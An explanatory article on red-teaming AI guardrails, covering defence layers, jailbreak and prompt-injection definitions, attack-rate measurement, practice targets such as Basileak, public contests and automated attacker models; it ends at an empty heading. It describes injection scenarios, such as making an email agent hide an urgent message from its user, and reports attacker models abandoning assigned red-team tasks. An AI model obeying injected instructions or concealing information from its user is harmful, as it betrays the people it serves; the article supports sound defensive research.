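# Testing AI guardrails with deliberately weak or uncensored language models: methods, evidence and ethics

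## What guardrails are, and three ways a weak model can test them

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the assistants on bank and shop websites. Their training text includes information that developers don't want them to give out, such as instructions for making explosives. Companies that deploy an assistant also connect it to their own data, such as customer records, internal rules and sometimes passwords that should not be there. A guardrail is anything that stops a model from giving harmful or confidential output. Developers can train it into the model or add it around the model as a filter or monitor.

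Owners of guardrails want to know how and how often they fail before outsiders do. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Some red-teamers use a second language model that is weak, either because someone built it to fail or because it no longer refuses requests. The weak model can be a practice target, the attacker, or a baseline for judging a guarded model, meaning one that runs with its usual guardrails.

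### The layers of protection

In a bank's assistant, for example, the innermost protection is refusal training. A model trained only on raw text doesn't reliably refuse requests, so developers train it to refuse some, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rated highly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that these ratings can be inconsistent or systematically flawed. The resulting errors are of two kinds. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the NPR journalist Huo Jingnan, says that some harmful requests get through, while users complain about refusals of harmless ones.

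The next guardrail is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users normally don't see. The bank might tell its assistant to stick to banking and to discuss only the account of the customer who has logged in. A system prompt is easy to write and change, but it is only text, and the model processes it together with whatever the customer types. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, advises against treating the system prompt as a secret or a security control in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. Even without seeing the exact wording, attackers can work out many of the prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching the replies.

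Filters sit outside the model. An input filter checks the customer's message before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the answer before the customer sees it. Many filters are themselves language models that only classify text as harmful or not, so attackers can fool them too.

Limits on data and tools don't depend on the model behaving well. If the bank's software gives the assistant only the logged-in customer's records, no prompt can make it reveal another customer's balance. OWASP recommends putting such permission checks in ordinary, auditable software and giving each AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending email) only the privileges its task needs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly suggests designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output once malicious people have access to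 it. Monitoring comes last. The operator logs what users do, and bans an attacker or fixes a vulnerability after the fact.

Stacking these layers is called defence-in-depth, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as layers of independent safeguards. The benefit depends on that independence. Suppose refusal training stops nine harmful requests in ten, and an output filter stops nine in ten of the remainder. One request in a hundred gets through. But if the filter misses exactly the requests that the training missed, it adds nothing, and one in ten gets through. NIST warns that detection systems may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor, so designers can't take independence for granted. Testing the bank's complete assistant won't show whether its layers fail on the same requests, so testers need a version with a layer missing to find out.

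### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks

People use these three words loosely, and the failures behind them call for different repairs.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a guarded model to do what its guardrails should prevent. For example, a user might talk the bank's assistant into writing a scam email. The user is the attacker, and the victim is usually someone outside the conversation.

In a prompt injection, the model follows an outsider's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. For example, a customer asks the assistant to summarise an incoming message, and the assistant acts on an instruction in that message. The customer has done nothing wrong and may well be the one harmed. NIST calls this the indirect form and traces it to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Older database software had a similar flaw, which let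 attackers slip commands into a form field, and the programmer Simon Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with it. By March 2024, people confused prompt injection with jailbreaking so often that Willison (2024) wrote a post to distinguish them. Under Willison's test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere.

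Usage of "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" still varies. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and NIST uses the term "direct prompt injection" when the attacker is the user. In a 2026 note, Willison discusses research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models still cannot reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input.

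A leak is the disclosure of confidential information. A jailbreak or a prompt injection can cause one, but so can a plain question. NIST notes that models will sometimes repeat private information from the conversation's background material simply because a user asks. In one study it cites, a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. A leaked prompt is harmless if it only tells the model to be polite, but not if it contains a database password. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, from the security training company SecureFlag, extends the concern to everything an application feeds its model behind the scenes, including retrieved documents and descriptions of the available tools. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's 2026 list has separate entries for prompt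 injection, disclosure of sensitive information and exposure of hidden context.

A good score on one type of failure can't replace tests for the others. A model could refuse every request for a scam email and still forward a customer's statement to a stranger because a message contained an instruction to do so.

### What "weak" can mean

A less capable model is weak in the everyday sense that it is small or old and gets things wrong. It may have had thorough refusal training, and it may also be unable to give a useful answer to a dangerous question, whatever its guardrails. Lack of ability and lack of restraint are separate properties, and much confusion comes from treating a model that is easy to trick as dangerous, or one that answers badly as safe.

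A deliberately vulnerable model, such as Basileak, is a model or application built to leak fake secrets so that people can practise attacking it. Because the secrets are worthless, nobody gets hurt when it fails.

An uncensored model is one whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed or weakened. It is usually open-weight, meaning its developer has published it as files that anyone with enough computing power can run and change. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that anyone with an open-weight model can trivially switch off the filters supplied with it. WYSU counted over 6,000 models of one uncensored type on the hosting site Hugging Face in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. Buyers and sellers of such models also use "uncensored"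 for models that never had any safety training.

A helpful-only model is an internal version that the developer makes for testing, without refusal training. Unlike an uncensored model, it never had refusals to remove, so the developer doesn't have to wonder whether removing them damaged something else.

Finally, testers can take a guarded model and switch off only its outer filters, leaving the refusal training in place. This measures the inner layer by itself, and the difference between that result and the result for the complete system is what the filters contribute. In the arithmetic above, the bank would learn from this run whether its filter catches anything its model doesn't.

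### Practice target, attacker, baseline

A weak model can serve as a practice target in place of the system under test. For example, a bank's security trainee might try to get a fake password out of a deliberately vulnerable chatbot. The instructor knows the password is there and which defences are missing, so if the trainee can't find it, or a scanning tool reports no problems, the trainee or the tool has missed a known flaw. The exercise shows how well they can find such flaws, but it provides no information about the bank's real assistant.

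As an attacker, the weak model writes the attempts to get past the guardrails. NIST describes the usual arrangement for automated red-teaming, with one model as attacker, another as target, and a judge that decides whether the target's answer counts as a failure. A guarded model may decline to write attacks because they resemble what it was trained to avoid, but an uncensored model won't. So the bank's red team has an uncensored model write a thousand varied attempts against a test copy of the assistant and counts how many succeed. This tests whether the assistant's guardrails hold under sustained attack, though a low count could mean either that the guardrails are strong or that the attacker is poor at its job.

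Testers can use the weak model as a baseline by giving it the same requests as the guarded model and comparing the answers. The comparison shows how much of the guarded model's apparent safety comes from its guardrails and how much from a lack of knowledge or ability. Suppose a developer puts 100 harmful questions to its guarded model and to the helpful-only version, and the guarded model gives usable answers to 4. If the helpful-only version answers 90, the guardrails are preventing most of the harmful answers the model could give. If it answers only 6 because the questions are too hard for it, the guarded model's score is almost no evidence that the guardrails work.

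For the comparison to work, the two models should differ in their guardrails and as little else as possible. A helpful-only version of the same model comes close to this. An uncensored copy comes fairly close if uncensoring it did not change its abilities, which testers have to check. A smaller model from another company differs in many other ways.

### Counting failures

The standard score in this field is the attack success rate, which is the number of requests for which the guardrails failed divided by the number tested. If a tester sends 50 harmful requests and 4 of them get harmful answers, the rate is 8%. The rate depends a surprising amount on the test as well as the model.

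Start with the number of attempts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on Monday and an answer on Tuesday. Imagine ten requests, each with a 20% chance of getting past the guardrails on any one try. With one try each, about two succeed, and the rate is 20%. Now allow five tries each and count a request as a failure of the guardrails if any of the five gets through. The chance for each request becomes 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so roughly seven of the ten succeed. The model is the same one as before. In general, a chance of *p* per try becomes

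1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

after *K* tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the formula to show that a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries. It assumes that the tries are independent and the chance fixed, and a real attacker who learns from each refusal satisfies neither condition.

Published comparisons have had this problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method needed only one success among 392 answers per request, while the second had a single answer. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a version of the open-weight model Llama 2 without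 any jailbreak, 50 times each at a very random setting, and recorded a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

The 83% should also be discounted because many of the 160 requests weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found one that would clearly break the policy in question if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly fine. Any statement of the result should therefore include the number of attempts and describe the requests chosen. Bengio and colleagues, for example, reported that prompt injections succeeded about half the time against models released up to July 2025. That figure was for ten attempts, and it would mean little without that detail.

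Then a person or a program has to decide what counts as a failure. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests, or 150 cases per attack. One attack relied on translation into less common languages. For that attack, a judge that looked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases counted 144 successes, or 96.0%. A stricter judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 4, or 2.7%. When the researchers looked at one model's answers, they found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped with it. The study is small, its models are old, and nobody has validated the stricter judge for this use, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the two judges' counts.

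Even a fairly good judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which systems A and B both fail on half of all requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Out of 100 requests to A, the judge spots 38 of the 50 real failures and wrongly flags 8 safe answers, for a measured failure rate of 46%. Out of 100 requests to B, it spots 45 and wrongly flags 15, for a rate of 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. Comparing a guarded model with an uncensored one carries the same risk, because the two may write in quite different styles and the judge may err differently on each. Leaks are easier to score. A tester can plant a harmless fake secret, such as a made-up account number, in the system and search the output for it. The search will miss a secret that the model has translated or broken into pieces, but it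 will hardly ever mistake a harmless answer for a leak.

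## Practice on models built to fail: training targets and public contests

Most practice targets contain a planted secret, like those companies put in their own assistants, and the trainee has to get the model to reveal it. The builder of a training target makes sure this is possible. In a public contest, organisers or rival players try to protect the secret, while hundreds or thousands of people try to extract it for points or prizes.

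### Basileak and PromptMe

OWASP's *Basileak* is a version of Falcon 7B, a small open-weight model, fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of resisting for a while and then giving up a fake secret. OWASP likens it to DVWA (Damn Vulnerable Web Application), a deliberately insecure website that security students attack for practice. The argument for building it is that nobody can responsibly try aggressive attacks on systems with real users, and that synthetic test sets don't reproduce a conversation in which someone gradually persuades a model to give in.

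The exercise is a six-stage capture-the-flag game, in which players prove success by producing a hidden string called a flag. In the first stage, the model refuses by default. Each later stage focuses on one type of manipulation, such as false claims of authority, and a player who finds the right approach gets the flag and a hint about the next stage. Basileak repeats a fixed refusal up to three times and then complies, so trainees see that a scripted refusal does little to stop someone who keeps asking.

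The model runs on the trainee's own computer (the smaller version takes up less than 5 gigabytes), so practice attacks needn't touch anyone else's system. OWASP rules out using Basileak in production, on any system with real users, data or credentials, or to get past the safeguards of production AI. The first two bans make sense because a model trained to hand over fake passwords would probably hand over real ones too.

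The current version, R4, scored 74.5 out of 100 in the project's own evaluation, a grade C. A high score here means that the model gave way reliably and at the right stage, whereas in most security tests it means that the system resisted. The missing points matter for teaching because if Basileak refuses a trainee who has used the right technique for the stage, the trainee may conclude that the technique doesn't work, and if it gives up the flag too early, the trainee gets unearned credit. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each is worth about two points on average, and a small change in score between versions wouldn't mean much.

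OWASP's PromptMe consists of vulnerable applications whose flaws are in the software around the model, whereas Basileak's flaws are in the model itself. An application might, for example, use the model's output without checking it or give the model data it doesn't need. Developers can fix such flaws in ordinary code, but they can fix Basileak only by retraining it or putting safeguards around it. PromptMe is probably closer to the daily work of developers at a bank that rents its model and writes the rest of the assistant itself. Basileak is better practice for the people who will attack the finished assistant.

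### The contests before 2025

The early contests used models that developers have long since replaced, so their success rates don't describe current systems. Later organisers have kept many of the contests' design ideas.

Tensor Trust, a game that researchers at UC Berkeley and Georgia Tech released in 2023, made every player both attacker and defender. Each player had a virtual bank account behind a language model and wrote the instructions that protected it (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023, *Tensor Trust*). The model was supposed to say "access granted" only to someone who entered the secret access code. Other players tried to extract the code or get the model to say the words without it, and took part of the balance if they succeeded. The game saved a defence only if the real code worked, because otherwise the best defence would have been a useless model that never granted access to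 anyone.

In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the game's records up to February 2024. Most individual attacks failed, but at least 3,316 of the 4,415 accounts that other players attacked, or three quarters, were breached at least once.

A capture-the-flag contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, separated defence from attack. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams first built defences around GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, using a system prompt, a conventional program that filtered the output, and a second filter that was a language model. The organisers then tested each defence on ordinary requests unrelated to the secret it was meant to protect, and accepted 44 of the 72. Attackers broke all 44 at least once.

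The three winning defences all put decoy secrets in the system prompt. This worked until attackers had collected the decoys and could recognise them. Long conversations also helped the attackers. Of the successful chats, 15% took four or more messages, compared with about 6% of unsuccessful ones. A test that sends each model a single message would miss some of these failures.

Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera, has been online since May 2023 and has had more than a million players. At each level, the player tries to get a chatbot to reveal a password protected by a different defence. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with the game in October and November 2024, described in *Gandalf the Red*. They gave each player one of three OpenAI models at random and one of three kinds of chatbot: a general assistant, a summariser or a chatbot limited to a few topics.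 After two easy levels, players faced three defences in random order. One blocked certain strings of text, one used a second model to check whether the user was acting suspiciously, and one was a longer and stricter system prompt. The last level combined all three.

Players reached the combined level only after beating each of the three defences separately. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of them beat it, depending on the kind of chatbot. To find out why the combination was much harder, the researchers resubmitted the last prompt of each session to all three defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks triggered all three, so the defences were catching different attacks, as defence-in-depth requires.

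### What a defence costs ordinary users

A contest that rewards only secrecy will produce defences that nobody would want to use. Pfister and colleagues therefore scored each defence on two measures. The first, *Q*, is security, for which they used the share of attackers who never succeed. The second, *R*, is usefulness, for which they used the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and looks for the defence with the highest value of

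(1 − λ)*Q* + λ*R*.

Suppose a strict defence stops 95% of attackers but leaves only 70% of customers undisturbed, while a mild one stops 80% of attackers and leaves 98% of customers undisturbed. A bank that cares mostly about security might set λ, the weight given to customers, at 0.2. The strict defence then scores 0.90 and the mild one about 0.84. For a shop that weighs security and customers equally, the scores are 0.83 and 0.89, so it should choose the mild one. The best defence therefore depends on how much a blocked customer matters to whoever is choosing.

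*R* was hard to measure. For most defences, the result changed a great deal when the researchers replaced 1,000 ordinary requests with 60 legitimate ones that they had written to look suspicious. Counting blocks also misses some of a defence's drawbacks, because the protective system prompts made answers shorter and changed their content even when the model refused nothing. The strict prompt did this more than the weak one.

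Ending suspicious users' sessions involves the same trade-off. In a simulation with the Gandalf data, ending a session after three flagged messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every separate defence. It would also cut off some innocent users who phrase things oddly. The number depends on the application, and the researchers had to build their innocent sessions artificially by stringing together unrelated requests.

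### Contests with AI agents, 2025 and 2026

In the newer contests the target is usually an agent with tools, and the attacker often works through a document or message that the agent reads. LLMail-Inject (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, simulated an email assistant. Participants wrote an email to an imaginary user, who then asked the assistant for a summary or asked it a question. The attack counted only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to detect it, and the assistant sent a message the user hadn't asked for to the right address with the right content. Participants knew which defences they were facing and learned after each try how far their attack had got.

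In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions did all of this. The defences flagged roughly half of the emails. About 19% of the flagged emails triggered the assistant's sending tool, compared with 4% of those the detectors missed. Making an email subtle enough to pass the detectors apparently also makes it less likely to influence the assistant.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. This time nobody got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini, the better protected of the two models. It is the clearest example of a successful defence in any of these contests, but Abdelnabi and colleagues changed so many things between the phases that they can't tell which change stopped the attacks.

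Another of their results suggests that a low attack success rate doesn't always mean a system is secure. A technique called spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. With the smaller model, Phi-3, it stopped almost every attack when the assistant had to read many emails. The researchers suspect that Phi-3 couldn't handle the marked text at all, in which case the assistant would have been useless to its user too.

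The saved attacks also worked when the researchers replayed them on models that had not been in the contest. They succeeded 22.8% of the time against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 32% of the time against a Meta model specially trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks from older test sets had succeeded less than 5% of the time against both models. Those test sets rely on a few templates, while the contest's attacks often read like normal work email.

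Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a public arena in which people attack anonymised models from the leading developers for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, covers a challenge held in March and April 2025 with 22 models and 44 scenarios, such as an assistant with access to medical records. Players got every model to break its rules, across every kind of forbidden behaviour. Indirect attacks, which arrive through outside data, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The researchers then replayed a selection of effective attacks. With one try per behaviour, the attacks produced violations on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, most models came close to 100%.

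*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a later contest in the same arena. All attacks were indirect, and in nearly all of the 41 scenarios the attacker also had to keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and then give the user a summary that didn't mention it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. The number of successes kept rising in step with the number of attempts, with no sign that players were running out of attacks that worked.

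Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. In October, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that a new version for AI agents would offer $300,000 in prizes.

### How far the results carry

The organisers counted different things, which makes the contests hard to line up.

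| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successful attempts | What held | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, 2023–24 | 3,244 attackers | 415,644 | 7.9% | At most a quarter of attacked accounts | Chen and colleagues |
| SaTML, 2024 | 163 registered teams | 137,063 chats | 4% | None of 44 defences | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Gandalf experiment, 2024 | 15,448 players | 279,675 prompts | – | Combined defence, against 94–97% of those who reached it | Pfister and colleagues |
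| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | 839 people | 461,640 | Under 1% (first phase) | Full stack on GPT-4o-mini (second phase) | Abdelnabi and colleagues |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 people | 1.8 million | About 3% | None of 22 models | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
| Gray Swan, published 2026 | 464 people | 271,588 | About 3% | None of 13 models | Dziemian and colleagues |

The share of successful attempts was almost the same in the two Gray Swan contests, but the scenarios, rules and players all changed, so comparing the rates doesn't show whether agents improved in between. The rate within a single contest also depends on which attempts are counted. In the later contest, players could try an attack freely and ask for a verdict only when they thought it had worked. About 3% of all attempts succeeded, compared with about 13% of those submitted for judging.

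A single successful attack proves that a defence can fail, but an unbroken defence has withstood only the people who took part and the effort they made. The participants are volunteers, a mixture of curious beginners and a few experts. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled players had a disproportionate influence on the results. In Gandalf, a player who got bored and left counts the same as one who tried everything and failed, so the 94% to 97% in the table may overstate the strength of the combined defence.

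Players also spend their effort unevenly. In LLMail-Inject, teams often worked out an attack on one level and then reused it on others, where it succeeded quickly and made those levels look easy. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore measured the share of teams attempting a level that eventually solved it. On the level where the attack had to make the assistant send out a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of teams got past a text classifier, 32% past a language model acting as judge, and 17% past all the defences together. Across all levels, successful teams made an average of about 89 submissions before first beating the classifier and about 506 before first beating the judge. These figures are more useful for deciding which filter to buy than the share of all submissions that succeeded.

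The artificial secret also limits the results. Gandalf's chatbot should never reveal its password to anyone, so a filter can look for that string. A bank's assistant must tell each customer their own balance and nobody else's, which a list of forbidden strings cannot enforce. Pfister and colleagues caution that password extraction is a narrow task. The agent contests come closer to real work, but their tools and data are still simulated. In the 2026 contest, the attacker saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which few real attackers would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns.

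Some of these gaps may close, though a win against Basileak still won't be evidence about the bank's assistant. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan is also running a three-week public bounty on agents in the form companies deploy.

### Whether practice makes better defenders

Basileak's score measures how reliably the model fails, and a contest's leaderboard records who won, but neither shows whether anyone later built a safer system at work. Tensor Trust's records offer some indirect evidence, because players could read every attack on their account and then rewrite their defence.

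Chen and colleagues followed 12,531 break-ins. The owner came back within a week in only 27% of cases, but 78% of those who did changed their defence. Near-copies of the successful attack worked against the owner's account 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterwards. Against other players' accounts, they worked about 25% of the time throughout. A stricter comparison used the 203 break-ins in which near-copies had been tried against both the owner and other players, before and after the change. The success rate against owners fell by 24.5 percentage points more than the rate against other players (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2).

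So players who saw how they had lost could usually fix that particular weakness. But this wasn't a controlled trial of training, because players chose whether to change anything and attackers chose whether to return. The study also followed one account against one family of attacks, so it can't show whether the owner would have defended a different system any better. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign some developers to practise on a target like Basileak, then have red-teamers attack what both groups build.

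When an attack broke a player's defence, the player also used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached that player. Nearly a quarter of all successful hijacks used a text that the attacker had first received as a victim. Most of this reuse came from players who were already attacking a lot, and the game permitted attacks, so it isn't evidence that practice turns defenders into criminals. But it is relevant to how instructors should run exercises. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can repair their defences from a description of the technique, without the full text of the attack.

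## Controlled experiments with uncensored models as attackers

People in the contests chose their own targets and stopped when they got bored or won, so no two systems faced quite the same effort. An attacking language model will make the same number of attempts against every target, under the same instructions. Researchers can then change the attacker, the target or the defence one at a time and measure the effect on the attack success rate.

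### Attackers that decline the job

Even a guarded model that agrees to write attacks may not complete the task. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, instructed four reasoning models (models that work through a problem in notes before they answer) to persuade nine other models to answer harmful requests. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 typically stopped once it had succeeded, often citing ethical or safety constraints, and Qwen3 235B frequently misread its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

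An attacker's refusals make the target look stronger than it is. If an attacker writes attacks for only 60 of 100 requests and half of those attacks work, the study records a success rate of 30%, though an attacker that never refused might have reached 50%. Refusals distort comparisons between attackers even more, because a more capable model with thorough refusal training can score below a weaker one with none, which would hide any link between ability and success.

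So researchers use uncensored models as attackers, or helpful-only ones if they work for a developer. Models used as judges can also refuse to deal with harmful text, which causes errors unrelated to the scoring method. For this reason, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six ways of scoring jailbreaks, uses an uncensored model for the five that need a general-purpose language model.

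### Attacker, target and judge

The attacker, target and judge usually run in a loop. The attacker gets a harmful request and writes a message, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply. The attacker then changes its approach based on the reply and tries again, until the judge records a success or the attempts run out.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). "Black box" means that the attacker has access only to the target's replies, as an ordinary user would. In PAIR, the attacker learns from earlier tries, but the target has no memory of them. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which Mehrotra and colleagues published about two months later, develops several versions of the message at once, drops the unpromising ones and continues from the rest.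 Researchers still use both methods, with newer models in the three roles.

### The capability gap

A study with one attacker can't show how much its result depends on that attacker. Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, therefore tested 22 attackers, all with their refusals removed, against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a standard test set of 400 harmful requests. HarmBench's own classifier judged the responses. The researchers measured general ability with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

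More capable models were better attackers. The paper reports a very high correlation between ability and success, though it gives the figure as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. Success also dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Good attackers tended to do well on the social science parts of the exam, and Panfilov and colleagues take this as a reason for developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. That may be right, but a model that does well in psychology usually does well in chemistry too, so exam scores don't separate persuasion from general ability very well.

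To turn the second finding into a prediction, the researchers defined a capability gap. If *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* the target's, both as fractions between 0 and 1, then

gap = log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − log(*t*/(1 − *t*)).

The function log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), known as the logit, stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.81 to the logit, twice as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.60. This makes sense for an exam, where the last few questions are usually the hardest to get right. The gap is zero when attacker and target are equally capable, and negative when the attacker is weaker.

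The researchers then fitted a line for each target, relating the gap to the attack success rate *s*:

log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *k* × gap + *b*.

Here *k* describes how much a better attacker helps, and *b* how easily an attacker of equal ability succeeds. The lines have an R² of 0.83, meaning that the gap accounts for about 83% of the variation in success against a target. Only the early Llama models don't follow the pattern.

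The strongest attacker in the study scored 0.62, which gives a logit of log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. A hypothetical target that scores 0.80 has a logit of log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. If that target has *k* = 2 and *b* = 0, the formula predicts that the attacker would succeed on 14% of requests, while an attacker as capable as the target would succeed on 50%. A tester who had only the weaker attacker would see the 14% and might feel reassured.

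Real targets have very different values of *k* and *b*. At the same gap of −0.90, the fitted lines predict under 1% for Llama-2-7B and about 73% for Qwen-2.5-72B. So the gap alone is almost useless for predicting results against a model that nobody has attacked yet. The R² of 0.83 doesn't help, because it measures how closely each line fits the data for its own target. A tester would have to run several attackers of different strengths against the new model, fit a line and extend it to stronger attackers, assuming that it stays straight.

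The data for each line are also noisy. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 14% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 26%, and the first 50 requests on a list aren't a random sample. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) first appeared in May of that year, with somewhat over 500 pairs. By the time it appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, its title used the more cautious "Trends" instead of "Laws".

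Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human red-teaming will eventually stop working, because models become more capable each year and human testers don't. Meanwhile, they expect better open-weight models to make existing systems easier to attack. Their forecast represents a person's ability as a fixed exam score, which probably doesn't capture what a skilled red-teamer does. People also learn from each other's attacks and can use AI models to write new ones. Human players still broke every model in the Gray Swan contest published in March 2026. That contest tested prompt injection in agents, so it doesn't refute the forecast for jailbreaks, but it gives no sign that human testers will soon become useless.

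### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff and colleagues gave their attackers 70 harmful requests to pursue in ten-turn conversations. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with small talk and escalate. Three judges scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

The study's best-known result, a success rate of 97.14%, is the share of requests (68 of 70) that got a top-scoring reply in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Results for individual models varied widely. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target for 90% of the requests. Qwen3 235B did so for only 12.86%, partly because its messages kept revealing its plans to the targets. Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to two of the 70 requests across all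 four attackers, while DeepSeek-V3 gave one to 90%.

DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring replies to about 4% of the same requests when asked directly. A company that tested only with direct requests would have concluded that the model was nearly safe.

Hagendorff and colleagues believe that reasoning is essential to these attacks. They repeated part of the experiment with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker, since it doesn't reason in this way and seldom refuses, and only 4 of 900 replies got the top score. This is decent evidence, but the control covered only a random subset of the requests. Reasoning clearly isn't enough, since Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, achieved an average harm score of 0.55, compared with 0.885 for DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning. The instructions also mattered, as the attackers didn't seem able to succeed when the researchers told them to jailbreak the target but gave no advice on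 how to do it.

### Uncensored attackers against models from 2026

The targets in both studies are now old. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a larger campaign at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence against three newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An uncensored open-weight model attacked all three with the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two methods: TAP's search, and a single message that reframes the request persuasively, with no retry. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the reply was harmful.

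| Target | Search (TAP) | Single persuasive message | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

These rates look similar to those from the contests, but here a whole search, with all the messages in it, counts as one attempt.

The newest model did worst, but Franco changed the attacker between the two rounds of testing, from an uncensored version of Qwen3-32B to an uncensored version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. If better models make better attackers, as Panfilov and colleagues found, some of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could be due to the new attacker. Testing Fable 5 with the new attacker as well would settle the question. The study also can't confirm or refute the capability curve, because that requires testing each target against several attackers of different strengths.

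The models' weaknesses hardly overlapped. Opus 4.8 complied more often with technical requests, such as exploit development, where both Fable models were close to perfect. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of the requests about psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation. Buyers could therefore reasonably prefer one model for a security product and another for a counselling service.

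Franco also tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with older methods that don't adapt to the target's replies, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a stock role-play. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). A search broke the same models on 8.52% and 5.02% of requests, so a tester who knew only the older methods would have underestimated how vulnerable they were.

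### How often the judge is wrong

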